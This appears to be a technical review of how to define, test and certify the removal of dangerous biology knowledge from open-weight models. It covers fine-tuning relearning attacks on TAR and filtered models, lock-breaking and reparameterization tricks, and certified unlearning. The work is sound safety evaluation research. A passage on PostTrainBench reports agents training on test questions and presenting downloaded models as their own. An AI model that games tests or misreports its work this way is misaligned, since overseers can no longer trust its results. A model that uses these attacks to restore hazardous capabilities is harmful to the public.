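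| | Attack with papers | Attack with exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 24,453 biology papers | 1,020 WMDP-bio questions |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00001 and 0.00003 |
| Batch | 16 passages of 2,048 tokens | 6 questions |
| Test | Harder subset of WMDP-bio, and a version with options hidden | 255 other WMDP-bio questions |
| Comparison or target | The unfiltered model's score | 60 percent |
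| Result | Resistant for up to 10,000 steps | 48% after 510 steps at the lower rate, 62% after 126 at the higher |

The training data probably matters most. In 126 steps the attacker used about 750 exam questions, less than one pass through the set. The full attack with papers used about 4,000 times as many tokens. The test questions came from the same benchmark as the training questions, so training could teach the model their style, as Feng and colleagues found with TOFU, and perhaps some facts that the two sets share.

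Rosati and colleagues also counted steps to a target exam score of 60 percent, which neither model seems to have reached before the attack. The unfiltered model scored 43 percent on the harder subset, so an attack that raises the filtered version to 60 percent has probably done more than reverse the filtering. Even the undefended Llama model started at 48 percent and needed training to reach the target.

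Scores from different versions of the test aren't comparable either. Llama 3.1 8B started at 48 percent here, but its instruction-tuned version scored 65 percent on the harder subset when O'Brien and colleagues tested it. Showing the answer options may also make an attack look more successful than it is. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by altering activations rather than weights, the multiple-choice score rose surprisingly far, but the attack failed when the options were hidden. They suspect the models had learned tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

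The developers' result is in some doubt because O'Brien and colleagues report only one learning rate, and a higher one might have broken the filter sooner. Their rate lay between the rate at which the exam attack failed and the rate at which it succeeded, but the batches were so different that this comparison is weak evidence.

The exam attack is therefore weak evidence that knowledge of virology came back. The evidence would be stronger if the filtered model had also improved with the options hidden, and if the unfiltered model had gained less from the same practice. The attack does refute any claim that no fine-tuning attack of a few hundred steps can raise the filtered model above 60 percent on WMDP-bio.

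### Tests with a fixed budget

Some recent papers run the same attack on every model and measure how much of the capability returns. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) fine-tuned each unlearned model on 50 documents from the forget set for five passes, in batches of four, with a learning rate of 0.00001. They capped the attack at 500 steps, but if each document is one training example, it ends after about 63.

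They chose this budget to compare unlearning methods and kept it fixed. They state that a stronger attack would recover more from every model, so the results rank the methods but don't measure how robust any of them is in absolute terms. A small budget is reasonable for this purpose, but the ranking might change at another setting, as the order of TAR and GradDiff did.

A small recovery under a fixed budget is also ambiguous. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack raised accuracy by 27 points for RMU, averaged over biology and cybersecurity questions. The gain was less than one point for three methods that had barely changed the model, because there was nothing to restore. It was about one point at most for three others that had damaged the model so badly that it could no longer do much of anything. A ranking based only on points recovered would put all six methods above RMU. Distinguishing these cases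 requires the score before the attack and a test of general ability.

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Deeb and Roger's held-out-facts attack on Llama 3.1 8B. The original model scored 57.6 percent on cybersecurity questions. RMU lowered this to 28.7 percent, and the attack brought it back to 54.6. The best version of their own method lowered it to 25.9 percent, and the attack brought it back only to 31.6. General knowledge on MMLU fell from 65.1 percent to 52.8 with RMU, but only to 64.7 with the new method.

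Their theory also shows how much such a result can depend on the length of the attack. They split the changes made by unlearning into separate directions in the model's activations. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change that the attacker reverses along each direction is

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × variance × steps)

where c is a constant and the variance measures how much the activations normally vary in that direction. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to reverse to the same degree. Unlearning that acts on low-variance directions would therefore look excellent after a short attack and could look much worse after a long one. Xiao and colleagues give a further argument that an attacker can't reliably rebuild these directions even with unlimited steps, but a test with one short budget can't check that.

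Measuring throughout the attack avoids relying on one stopping point. *TamperTest*, a testing framework, tracks safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning and summarizes the results as a "tamper resistance integral". The full curve is more useful for a removal claim, because a reader can see how much fine-tuning it takes to reach any chosen score. A single summary figure could be the same for a model that resists the attack and then fails suddenly as for one that fails gradually.

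Hossain and colleagues instead fixed the amount of searching at 40 configurations for each pairing of a model with an attack. They kept the configuration that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10 percent. They tested 21 open models, including five with added defences, against nine attacks. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from zero to one. The experiment measured willingness to answer harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether an attacker can restore missing knowledge, but the same search could be used to test that.

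### The rest of the bill

Recovery cost covers running the best attack, but not finding it. For TAR, the whole sweep of five learning rates with three runs each took about 2,500 steps, nearly 40 times the 66 steps of a successful run. Because each batch held only six short questions, the sweep still used less than one percent of the compute in a single attack with biology papers.

Failed runs add to the cost in the same way. If an attack works one time in five, an attacker needs five runs on average to succeed, and 14 for a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker also has to test the results to know which run worked. A developer could fairly include these costs for the first attacker, but a later one can copy published settings. For example, anyone who reads Qi and colleagues knows to raise the learning rate slowly when attacking TAR. It therefore makes sense to report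 the cost of finding the attack separately from the cost of repeating it.

The steps, compute and money an attack needs also depend on how much general ability the attacker's model is allowed to lose. When Hossain and colleagues raised the allowed loss from 10 to 20 percent, the attacks became more harmful. With no limit, some models scored as harmful but had lost so much ability that they might be of little practical help. Rosati and colleagues instead set the limit at a doubling of perplexity, so a run that counts as a success under one rule may count as a failure under the other.

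The defence can damage the model's general ability. Qi and colleagues found that the newer version of TAR lowered Llama 3 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 74.4 to 4.8 percent. The defended model also often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. An attacker might have to repair this damage too, which would raise the recovery cost. But a developer shouldn't get credit for that increase, since the model has already failed the requirement to stay useful.

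The success threshold can change the measured effort of an attack more than anything else. An earlier version of TAR scored about 25 percent on WMDP-bio in the standard format. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama's chat format and read the answers from the full replies, it scored above 45 percent without fine-tuning. With a threshold of 45 percent, an attacker would have needed no training steps in the chat format but many in the standard format.

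### What a compute budget must state

Qi and colleagues compare a well-defined claim to the rating on a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstood an expert using a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and nobody takes it as a promise about the sixteenth. A compute budget for a removal claim can be just as limited, provided that it states:

- **Size of the attack.** The number of parameters, tokens per step and steps, with the total in FLOP. If the developer also gives a price, it needs an hourly rate and a date.
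- **Permitted methods.** Full or low-rank fine-tuning, the optimisers and schedules, and anything the attacker may do to the weights before training.
- **Search.** The range of learning rates and other settings, the number of trials, and whether the total includes them.
- **Repetition.** The number of seeds, and the best result as well as the average.
- **Success.** The test, the format of the questions, the method of scoring and the score that counts as recovery, with the original model's score for comparison.
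- **Remaining usefulness.** How much general ability the model may lose before an attack counts as a failure.
- **Comparison runs.** What the same budget achieves on the undefended model and on a filtered baseline.
- **Reason for stopping.** Whether each run ended because it succeeded, because the model broke down or because the budget ran out. If the budget ran out after 510 steps, that attack at those settings needs more than 510 steps, and the recovery cost may still be lower because another attack could be cheaper.

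## Access to the weights and the attackers left out

A limit on training steps or dollars only constrains an attacker who can train the model. Most people who use AI can't, because they type questions into a service that a company runs. A claim that a capability has been removed may be true for these users but false for anyone with a copy of the weights, so a definition has to state which kind of access it assumes.

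### Three levels of access

An attacker who can only send queries can change only the prompt. Against this attacker, a hidden capability is nearly as safe as a missing one, and a developer can reasonably claim that no prompt tried so far brings it out. Not every developer can restrict access this way. Henderson and colleagues note that some research groups lack the infrastructure to host a model. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), proposes tiers of access based on a tool's risk and the kind of access a user would get. It argues that supervised queries can let more people use a tool than handing out copies would.

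A fine-tuning service gives the attacker more access. The customer uploads training data and pays by the token, while the company runs the training and keeps the weights. The company can fix the optimiser, cap the learning rate and the number of steps, and test the result before anyone uses it. This lets the company test almost every combination of settings it offers, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do. A service that allowed only the lowest learning rate would have stopped the attacks on TAR, at least for as long as they ran.

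The customer still chooses the data. Screening that data for dangerous subjects may not help, because five harmless examples were enough to undo RMU. A removal claim at this level should therefore cover harmless uploads as well as harmful ones.

An attacker with full weights can also change the architecture, the training objective and the way the model generates text, as *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* points out. The attacker can also use the model's internals without retraining it. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, consider attackers who fine-tune open genomic models or train probes on their activations, and find that fine-tuning sometimes recovers filtered knowledge quickly. At this level of access, a removal claim has to hold against whichever of these methods requires the fewest resources.

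Anyone with the weights can do everything that a customer of the hosted model can, so access to the weights can lower the recovery cost but never raise it. A removal claim that holds for full weights therefore also holds for a hosted copy of the same model, but not the other way round. A hosted model's weights can also leak without warning. Meta vetted the people who received its Llama model and made them accept restrictive terms, but someone still put the weights on BitTorrent. Henderson and colleagues conclude that developers should expect model parameters to get out eventually. A company that relies on hosting should say that its removal claim holds only as long as the weights stay secret.

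### Whom each definition leaves out

The proposals assume different attackers, and most of them name somebody they don't try to stop.

| Proposal | Access | What the attacker has | Attackers or attacks left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (CUT) | Mainly queries | Prompts, including automated jailbreaks | Anyone who can fine-tune the weights |
| *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* | Full weights or a fine-tuning service | Enough harmful data, but too little compute to pretrain a large language model | Training from scratch, direct editing of the model, reinforcement learning |
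| Henderson and colleagues | Full weights, including leaked ones | A known harmful task and a set of fine-tuning procedures | More advanced ways of adapting a model |
| Zheng and colleagues | Full weights | A new linear classifier trained on the released features | Anyone who alters the feature extractor |
| Siddiqui and colleagues | Full weights | The training data, minus the forgotten examples | Anyone with the forgotten examples |
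| Rosati and colleagues, on convergence rates | Full weights | Varying skill and budget | Training from scratch, distillation, attacks through the prompt |

Two of these proposals exclude anyone who could afford to train a model from scratch. A good argument for this is that such attackers don't need the release, and nothing in the released weights could stop them. But if none of the remaining attackers can afford the baseline, the definition could be circular.

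Let R be the recovery cost and B the cost of the baseline. Attackers with less than R to spend fail. Attackers with more than B succeed with or without the release, though it saves them B − R. The release determines whether an attacker succeeds only for those in between. Excluding everyone above B leaves this middle group, so a model can still fail the test. The filtered protein model fails because restoring it costs at most $79 and pretraining it costs about $19,000, which puts anyone with a few hundred dollars in the middle group.

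The exclusion therefore isn't circular, but it limits how much protection a pass implies. A model that passes offers protection only against people who can't afford the baseline. That means almost everyone if the baseline is pretraining a very large language model, but very few people if it is teaching a filtered protein model about viruses, which costs $79.

The immunization paper assumes that training a highly capable language model will stay too expensive for most attackers. This is reasonable for the largest models but not for small specialised ones. An organised group could raise $19,000 and is more worrying than a hobbyist with $50. The assumption also leaves out what rich attackers would save, although a well-funded laboratory may still care about getting months of work for free. Rosati and colleagues accept that even the need for a large training budget deters only attackers with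 little skill or money, and wouldn't stop a state's weapons programme.

The definition becomes circular when the developer sets the attacker's budget after measuring the defence. Weak resistance requires the model to withstand attack for longer than the attacker can afford. If "low-resourced" means unable to afford the attack that worked, every model meets this condition. The budget must therefore be fixed before the defence is measured, based on evidence about who the attackers are.

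Leaving out distillation is harder to justify. Some defences make the released weights hard to train, and distillation is an obvious way round them. The attacker copies the model's general competence into an ordinary network, then teaches that network the dangerous subject. This probably wouldn't recover hidden knowledge, which mostly didn't carry over to the fresh copies made by Lee and colleagues, so the attacker would have to do both the copying and the teaching.

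A complete copy costs about as much as pretraining, so excluding it rules out few additional attackers. Partial copies are cheaper. If the 20 to 35 percent of pretraining data that Lee and colleagues used to repair their damaged networks were also enough to remove a defence from the 3-billion-parameter protein model, the copying would cost roughly $5,000 to $9,000, including the computing needed to run the original network alongside the copy. This estimate extrapolates from much smaller language models on synthetic tasks, and nobody has tried it on a protein model. It does show that an attacker could afford distillation but not pretraining.

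A cost definition doesn't have to exclude either method. It uses only the lowest-cost attack in the family, so including a higher-cost attack doesn't change the result, and a low-cost attack should count.

### A skill sealed behind a password or key

A definition also has to say which secrets the attacker knows. Suppose a developer releases a model that can do advanced virology, but only for people who know a secret. Whether the skill counts as removed depends on how it is locked and on the definition.

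A trained password is the weakest lock. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned models to imitate a weaker model whenever the password was missing from the prompt. Fine-tuning on a small number of demonstrations restored the locked skill without the password. The skill was still in the network, so fine-tuning only had to undo the training that suppressed it. Any definition based on the attacker's cost would therefore class the skill as hidden rather than removed. *Locket* (2025) uses no password, so there is no secret to steal or share, and its locks resisted automated jailbreaks better than password locks did. Those attacks worked through the prompt, so the result is evidence of resistance to attackers who can only query the model, not to attackers who have its weights.

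El Feghali and colleagues put the secret in the arrangement of the weights instead. Their key is a list of swaps, each of which exchanges a small part of one layer with a matching part of another. The swaps involve about 5 percent of the parameters. They built the model in two stages:

1. Pretrain one set of weights so that it works as a language model both in its public arrangement and after the swaps.
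2. Fine-tune only the swappable parameters, in the swapped arrangement, on private data, with a penalty for any change in the public model's behaviour.

The test used 400 invented biographies and a model with 180 million parameters. The model recalled the private facts perfectly with the key and recalled none of them without it.

To attack the lock, El Feghali and colleagues fine-tuned the public model on half of the biographies and tested it on the rest, much as Deeb and Roger did with historical dates. After 100 passes through the data, it still scored zero on the held-out half. Two models that had never learned any of the biographies also scored zero, and all three memorised the training half at similar rates. With a partial key, accuracy stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90 percent of the swaps.

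The cost and information definitions give different results for this model. Without the key, the attacker gained no advantage over starting from a model that never had the knowledge, so the model meets the filtered-baseline standard for this attack. Under Deeb and Roger's information definition, the knowledge is clearly present, because different biographies would have produced different weights. Their held-out test detects remaining knowledge after most unlearning methods, but it does not detect it in this model.

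If the attacker has the key, the capability is no longer hard to restore, because recovery only requires rearranging the weights, with no training. The key for the small model fits in about 6 kilobytes, so it would be easy to leak, and the developer couldn't change the lock on copies that people had already downloaded. The lock protects the public from outsiders, but not from the developer's own staff, an authorised user who turns malicious, or a thief. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), which locks neural networks to protect their owners' property, explicitly assumes that the key is stored safely. Its threat model also leaves out attackers who exploit knowledge of how the method chooses its key.

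A true cryptographic lock would make opening the model as hard as solving a mathematical problem that people have good reason to think is hard. A developer could create one simply by publishing an encrypted virology textbook alongside a filtered model. Outsiders would gain nothing from the textbook, but few people would say the developer had removed it from the release. "Locked" seems a better word for this than "removed", and a developer who claims a capability is locked should say who holds the key.

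El Feghali and colleagues don't have that kind of proof. The small model has about 2^48,000 possible keys, too many to try one by one, but an attacker may not have to. The swappable parameters tend to differ in size from the others after fine-tuning, and a simple detector identified them with moderate success, though it couldn't determine how to rearrange them. El Feghali and colleagues leave open whether a structured search or an analysis of the activations could find the key, and whether any of this works in much larger models.

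### Expertise as a budget

Other locks have no secret key, and an attacker with the right technical knowledge can open them. Karatzikos, Vasilopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding open-weight genomic foundation models through weight locking*, tested one called spectral deformation on Evo-1-8k-base, an open genomic model. The lock is meant to stop people from undoing data filtering, and it rescales parts of the network to disrupt ordinary fine-tuning. This makes it harder to train new capabilities into the model but doesn't hide those it already has.

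With the strong version of the lock, standard full fine-tuning made the model worse at predicting whether a virus causes disease and which hosts it infects. Low-rank fine-tuning didn't improve its performance on virology either. An informed attacker did recover the ability to predict disease by splitting the altered weight matrices into chains of smaller factors before training, though this took extra computing. This attacker differed from the others mainly in knowing what the lock was and how to undo it. Karatzikos and colleagues have published their code, so the next attacker may need to understand much less.

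*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) also relies partly on attackers lacking know-how. It replaces blocks of the network with deeper ones that use more memory during training and make standard fine-tuning recipes unstable. Everyone who fine-tunes the model needs the extra memory, including people with harmless purposes, but someone who works out a stable recipe avoids the instability.

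Henderson and colleagues say that a self-destructing model should require an attacker to use more talent, as well as more compute and data. Their two formulas measure only data and compute, and none of the definitions in the table has a unit for expertise. Rosati and colleagues distinguish attackers by skill, but their measurements are in training steps and model size. Leaving out expertise can make a defence seem weaker or stronger than it is. A $50 attack may be out of reach for someone who has never trained a model, and a defence that looks strong against standard scripts may fail against an expert who has read about it.

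AI agents are making this kind of skill cheaper. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small base model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one H100 chip. The agents got no training data, starter code or settings, and no human helped them. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a 4-billion-parameter model at writing code. Its first training run timed out, so it cut the data from about 203,000 examples to 20,000 and raised the batch size. It then tracked down a missing configuration file and trained again. The model's score rose from zero to 37.3 percent. The attempt cost $4.62 in agent fees and at most about $30 for the chip.

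Across four base models and seven tests, the best agent in March 2026 averaged 23.2 percent, compared with 7.5 percent for the base models without further training and 51.1 percent for the versions their developers had professionally fine-tuned. The agent's gain partly reflects learning to answer in the right format, since the base models scored 18.1 percent when the prompt included worked examples. Agents did much better on some narrow tasks, and a relearning attack is also a narrow task with a clear score. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89 percent on a test of calling software functions, against 67 percent for Google's own fine-tuned version.

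By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) had reported a score of 32.9 percent on the same tests for the agent system Meta-Train, running GLM-5.2. Meta-Train averaged 29.6 percent on graduate-level science questions, compared with 36.2 percent for the professionally tuned models. *AutoTrainess* (2026) turns human experience of planning, data preparation, training and evaluation into reusable instructions for agents, and finds that agents with these instructions consistently beat agents that have only a command line. Expertise written down in this way is easy to copy, as are the published settings that break TAR.

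None of these studies tested whether an agent could restore a removed capability or defeat a lock, so they're only indirect evidence about attackers. The agents in Rank and colleagues' tests also cheated at times, by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model and presenting it as their own. An unskilled attacker who paid for a virology assistant might not notice that it had only memorised test answers. Hosted agents may also refuse openly dangerous requests, but they have little reason to refuse to fine-tune a model on harmless text, which is enough to undo some unlearning.

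Developers could measure this directly by giving a current agent the released weights, a set of practice questions and the same ten hours on one chip, then scoring the resulting model on questions it hasn't seen. The score would show what an attacker with about $35 and no training in machine learning can do, and developers would have to repeat the test as agents improve. For attackers with more skill, developers who claim to have removed a capability should say whether their tests included people who knew how the defence worked.

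## What turns a failed attack into a certificate

Even highly skilled testers learn very little about the recovery cost from one failed attack, because another attack might still work. They learn a lot from one success, because the lowest-cost attack that works sets the recovery cost.

### Upper and lower bounds

If an attack restores a capability for $50, that one successful run sets an upper bound of $50 on the recovery cost. It also refutes any claim by the developer that recovery costs more. Some developers make no such claim. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) introduces K-FADE, an unlearning method that aims to spare the model's other abilities. The paper does not claim that K-FADE resists fine-tuning, and reports that full fine-tuning undoes it. A company that hosts its model can reapply the change K-FADE made after each customer's fine-tuning, but nobody can do that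 to a downloaded copy.

Now suppose the attack costs $50 and fails. The recovery cost could still be $5, because a different attack might succeed at that price. To prove a lower bound, someone has to show that every attack in the family needs at least that much money to succeed. A certificate is a lower bound proved this way.

Lower and upper bounds are easy to confuse here, because a lower bound on the harm an attacker can do with some budget is an upper bound on the cost of that harm. O'Brien and colleagues write that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on a model's worst possible behaviour, and they think other attacks would probably get more harmful behaviour out of their filtered models. Such a bound doesn't establish a minimum cost, so their 10,000 steps of unsuccessful fine-tuning are evidence of resistance but not a certificate.

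Even for a single attack, a few failures are weak evidence if the outcome depends on chance. If three runs out of three fail, we can rule out only success rates above 63 percent with 95 percent confidence. If twenty out of twenty fail, the success rate could still be nearly 14 percent, which is plenty for an attacker who can keep trying.

Testing can produce a certificate if the family of attacks is a short list of exact procedures with no randomness, because the tester can run them all. A hosted fine-tuning service comes closest to this, but nobody can test every dataset a customer might upload. With open weights, the list of possible attacks is endless. This helps explain the pattern Hossain and colleagues describe, in which outsiders break defences in far fewer steps than the developers report. The developers measured how many steps their own attacks took, and readers treated that number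 as the minimum for any attack.

### What certified unlearning certifies

Privacy researchers already use the word "certified" for a different guarantee. Laws such as the European Union's data protection regulation let people demand that a company delete their data, but a model trained on the data may still reveal it. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) defined a removal as certified if nobody can reliably distinguish the resulting model from one trained without the data.

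Training involves random choices, so the same data can lead to many different models, and the definition has to compare probabilities. Let U be the model after unlearning, and let R be a model from a procedure that never sees the forgotten examples, such as retraining without them. For every set S of possible models, (ε, δ)-unlearning requires both of these:

P(U is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(R is in S) + δ

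P(R is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(U is in S) + δ

The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for cases that break the limit. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so, apart from δ, no outcome is more than about 10.5 percent likelier for one model than for the other. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* that retraining from scratch on the remaining data meets the definition with both numbers at zero.

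The definition concerns the weights themselves, so low error on the retained data isn't enough to meet it. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) note in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* that a large model may already fit its retained data perfectly before any unlearning. The original model would then pass a low-error test while still encoding everything it was supposed to forget. They therefore define the target as the simplest model that fits the retained data.

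Having nearly the same weights as a retrained model isn't enough either. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which each training example affects only one weight, and that weight stays at zero if the example is missing. An unlearning method could shrink the weight to almost nothing, but anyone who sees that it isn't exactly zero would know the model had been trained on the example. Guo and colleagues' method for linear classifiers adds random noise to the objective during the original training. To remove an example, it moves the weights to roughly where retraining would have put them, and the noise hides the remaining error.

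Matching a retrained model's outputs is not enough either. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove that two models can agree on every output and diverge after one training step. For example, suppose a model's output is a feature multiplied by an adjustable weight. In the retrained model the feature is 1 and the weight is 1, while in the unlearned model the feature is 10 and the weight is 0.1, so both output 1. A training step changes the weight in proportion to the feature, and the feature then multiplies that change, so the same step changes the unlearned model's output 100 times as much.

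Matching the retrained model's features can also take a lot of training time. Dolgova and colleagues constructed a case in which a model retrained without a tiny share of the data learns a feature that the original model never learned. Gradient ascent on the deleted data can then take almost as much training time as retraining to reach the same balance of features.

The noise used to get a certificate also harms the model's performance. The simplest way to get a certificate for a neural network is to cap the overall size of the weights and add noise once. By Koloskova and colleagues' formula, with ε just under 1 and δ at 0.00001, the noise in each weight would typically be about ten times the cap on all the weights together. In a model with 6.9 billion weights, the noise vector would be about 800,000 times as long as the longest weight vector allowed. Koloskova and colleagues instead add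 smaller amounts of noise over many steps of fine-tuning on the retained data, which preserves more of the model's performance.

### Why it doesn't bound the cost of a skill

An (ε, δ) guarantee does have a consequence for relearning attacks. An attack is one more operation on the weights, and a guarantee of this kind survives any further operation. So for every attack and every number of steps k:

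P(attack on U succeeds within k steps) ≤ e^ε × P(same attack on R succeeds within k steps) + δ

If an attack works 2 percent of the time on a model retrained on filtered data, and ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.00001, it works at most about 2.2 percent of the time on the unlearned model. This bound holds even for attacks nobody has thought of and for attackers who have the forgotten examples. It certifies that the unlearned model is hardly easier to attack than the retrained one, which no number of failed attacks could prove.

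The guarantee doesn't cover how hard the baseline is to attack. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models without viral sequences, so the models meet the privacy definition perfectly. Yet restoring the missing capability in the largest one cost at most $79. The certificate covers only the influence of the excluded sequences on the released weights, so an attacker who buys a few hours of computing and trains on those sequences doesn't violate it.

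The guarantee also covers only the records on the list. Koloskova and colleagues distinguish their goal, removing particular examples, from concept unlearning, which aims to remove a whole subject. To certify the removal of virology, a developer would first have to find every document that teaches it.

Developers also cannot get a useful guarantee for a large set of records by adding up the guarantees for single records. Training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the model, gives a certificate for each record without any unlearning. But for a group of k records, ε grows to k times its value for one. If ε were 0.01 for each of the 24,453 biology papers in the WMDP forget set, it would be about 245 for the whole set. The permitted ratio would then be around 10^106, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

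### Recovery time

To certify the cost of a skill, a developer needs a lower bound on the recovery time, the number of steps an attack takes to bring the loss down to a threshold. In their October 2026 work on information removal, Rosati and colleagues set out what form the bound would take. A certificate is a rule B that turns something measurable at release into a number of steps:

B(measurement) ≤ the smallest recovery time over all attacks in the family

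The rule has to hold for every model and every attack dataset in a stated class, so that a developer can measure a new model and get a guarantee without attacking it. An attack-relative certificate covers one attack, and a robust certificate covers a larger family. A lower bound on the number of attack steps is useful only if it is greater than one, because any attack that has something to recover needs at least one step.

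One natural candidate for the measurement is the amount of information left in the model. Mutual information is a standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and it is zero when they are independent. For filtering, Rosati and colleagues consider the mutual information between the weights and the harmful dataset. For unlearning, they use the mutual information between a model's internal representation and the right answers. If low mutual information meant slow recovery, a developer could certify a model by measuring it.

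### A model that knows nothing and learns in one step

Rosati and colleagues give a counterexample using a model with one adjustable number, a. The input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the correct output is X itself. The model outputs a × X, and the developer releases it with a = 0.

The output is then 0 whatever the input, so it carries no information about the answer. For any example, the squared loss is

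½ × (a × X − X)² = ½ × (a − 1)²

because X² is always 1. At a = 0 the loss is ½ and its slope is −1. One step of gradient descent with step size 1 moves a from 0 to 0 + 1 = 1, where the loss is zero. The model has gone from knowing nothing to answering perfectly in a single step.

The example also covers filtering. The developer can add separate weights for a useful task, train only those weights, using harmless data, and leave a at zero. The released weights are then independent of the harmful data and the useful task works, but recovery still takes one step. A lower bound on recovery steps that depends only on information must be the same for every model with zero information, including this one, so it can't exceed one step.

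The task is very easy, since the input already is the answer, but a single counterexample is enough to disprove a universal rule. Anyone who wants to exclude easy tasks has to add an assumption about difficulty, which isn't part of the information measure. The easy task also resembles the real problem more than it seems to, since a filtered language model has a head start too.

As with the filtered protein models, the removal claim is still true in the ordinary sense, but the missing knowledge does not imply that recovery would be expensive.

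Adding a second number to the model shows the difference between attack-relative and robust certificates. Suppose the output is a × b × X and the task is the same as before. If the developer releases the model with a = 0 and b = 0, both slopes are zero, because the slope for each number is a multiple of the other number. Gradient descent never changes either number, so its recovery time is infinite. But an attacker can set b to 1 by hand. The output is still 0 for every input, but one step of gradient descent on a now solves the task. The developer's certificate therefore holds against plain gradient descent but not against an attacker who edits one weight first.

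Conversely, a model can retain all the information and still recover slowly. Rosati and colleagues describe a model with a single weight that starts at zero. It trains on one harmful example, whose answer is +1 or −1, and many safe examples, whose answer is 0. If each of 100 training steps halves the distance between the weight and the current answer, the weight ends at +0.5 or −0.5 when the harmful example comes last. When it comes first, the safe examples shrink the weight to about 10⁻³⁰ in size, but its sign still matches the harmful answer.

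In exact arithmetic, the sign of the weight reveals the answer in both cases, so the information is the same, but the recovery times differ. An attacker who closes a tenth of the remaining distance with each step and wants to reduce the loss to 0.01 needs 12 steps in one case and 19 in the other. A model that had never seen the example would also need 19. The knowledge in the 19-step case is therefore gone as measured by recovery time under this attack, although anyone who checks the sign can still find the answer. A real network rounds its numbers and might lose such a faint trace, but a robust certificate would have to cover an attacker who checks the sign.

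### One function in many forms

Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. In the a × b × X model, for example, doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged. Switching between such settings is called reparameterization. No test of a model's answers can detect it, and it leaves both information measures unchanged. But it changes how fast the model learns, because the slope for each number depends on the size of the other. With a = 0, doubling b means that each update to a changes the output four times as much.

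Rosati and colleagues measured this effect on Pythia-160M, a small language model. They froze the model and attached a classifier for news articles that gave the same output for every article, so it held no information about the category. They then released it in fourteen versions that gave identical outputs and differed only in the scale of one fixed internal part. With the learning rate held constant, the full-scale version typically reached 70 percent accuracy in one step, and a version at one-fiftieth of the scale took about 306 steps. Versions at smaller scales had not reached that accuracy after 500 steps.

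With a suitably higher learning rate, every version above zero scale reproduces the full-scale run exactly. At one-fiftieth of the scale, the rate must be 2,500 times as high. Training failed at 500 steps because it used a single learning rate, which was too low for the small-scale versions. An evaluator who saw only those versions might wrongly conclude that they resist training.

It follows that a certificate can't exceed the recovery time of the fastest equivalent form:

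B(measurement) ≤ the smallest recovery time over all forms the attacker can reach

This applies to any measurement that stays the same when someone rewrites the model without changing its answers, which includes every test of those answers. A certificate could still be useful if restoring the capability were slow from every form of the model an attacker could reach. It can't rest on the published form alone, because the attacker can choose another.

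The comparison with a baseline needs the same care. In another experiment, Rosati and colleagues trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to classify news and then made it unlearn two of the categories. The unlearned model took 252 steps on average to recover, compared with 75 for a copy that had never had the news training, so it appears to pass a filtered-baseline test with a ratio of 3.4. But when they rewrote one unlearned copy without changing its outputs, its recovery time fell from 280 steps to 25. The ratio to the same 75-step baseline is then one third, which clearly fails the test.

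Neither ratio is sound. The team rewrote only the unlearned model, from a single run, and a rewritten baseline might also have learned faster. A proper ratio would use the fastest-learning form of each model, just as it uses the best learning rate for each. The untrained copy was also less useful than the unlearned model, scoring 34 percent rather than 96 percent on the categories that were meant to survive.

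### The filtered language model in a different form

In the most consequential test, Rosati and colleagues attacked two 6.9-billion-parameter models from O'Brien and colleagues, the unfiltered one and the strictly filtered one. They fine-tuned all the weights on 1,172 WMDP-bio questions, in batches of four for 293 updates, and kept 100 other questions for testing. They attacked each model both as released and in a rewritten form that produces the same outputs. They chose a form that trains faster for the filtered model and one that trains more slowly for the unfiltered model. Each figure in the table summarises three runs.

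| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median updates to 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, faster form | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slower form | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

As released, the filtered model was about 10 points behind on the training questions. In its faster form it caught up, scoring 69.3 percent against 68.9. Rewriting the model into that form takes one pass over part of the weights and needs no data or training, so it adds almost nothing to the attacker's work.

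Rosati and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from this than the experiment supports. They describe the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues reported as "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model", and suggest that filtering may give little or no resistance once evaluators account for the choice of parameterization.

The near-tie is on questions the models trained on, where a model can gain by memorising the answers. On the held-out questions, the filtered model's faster form closed about 9 of the 15 points between the two released models and remained 6 points behind. With only 100 test questions, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 5 points, so the remaining gap could be real or noise. The evidence for a tie is therefore weakest on questions the attacker hasn't supplied, where the knowledge that filtering removed should matter most.

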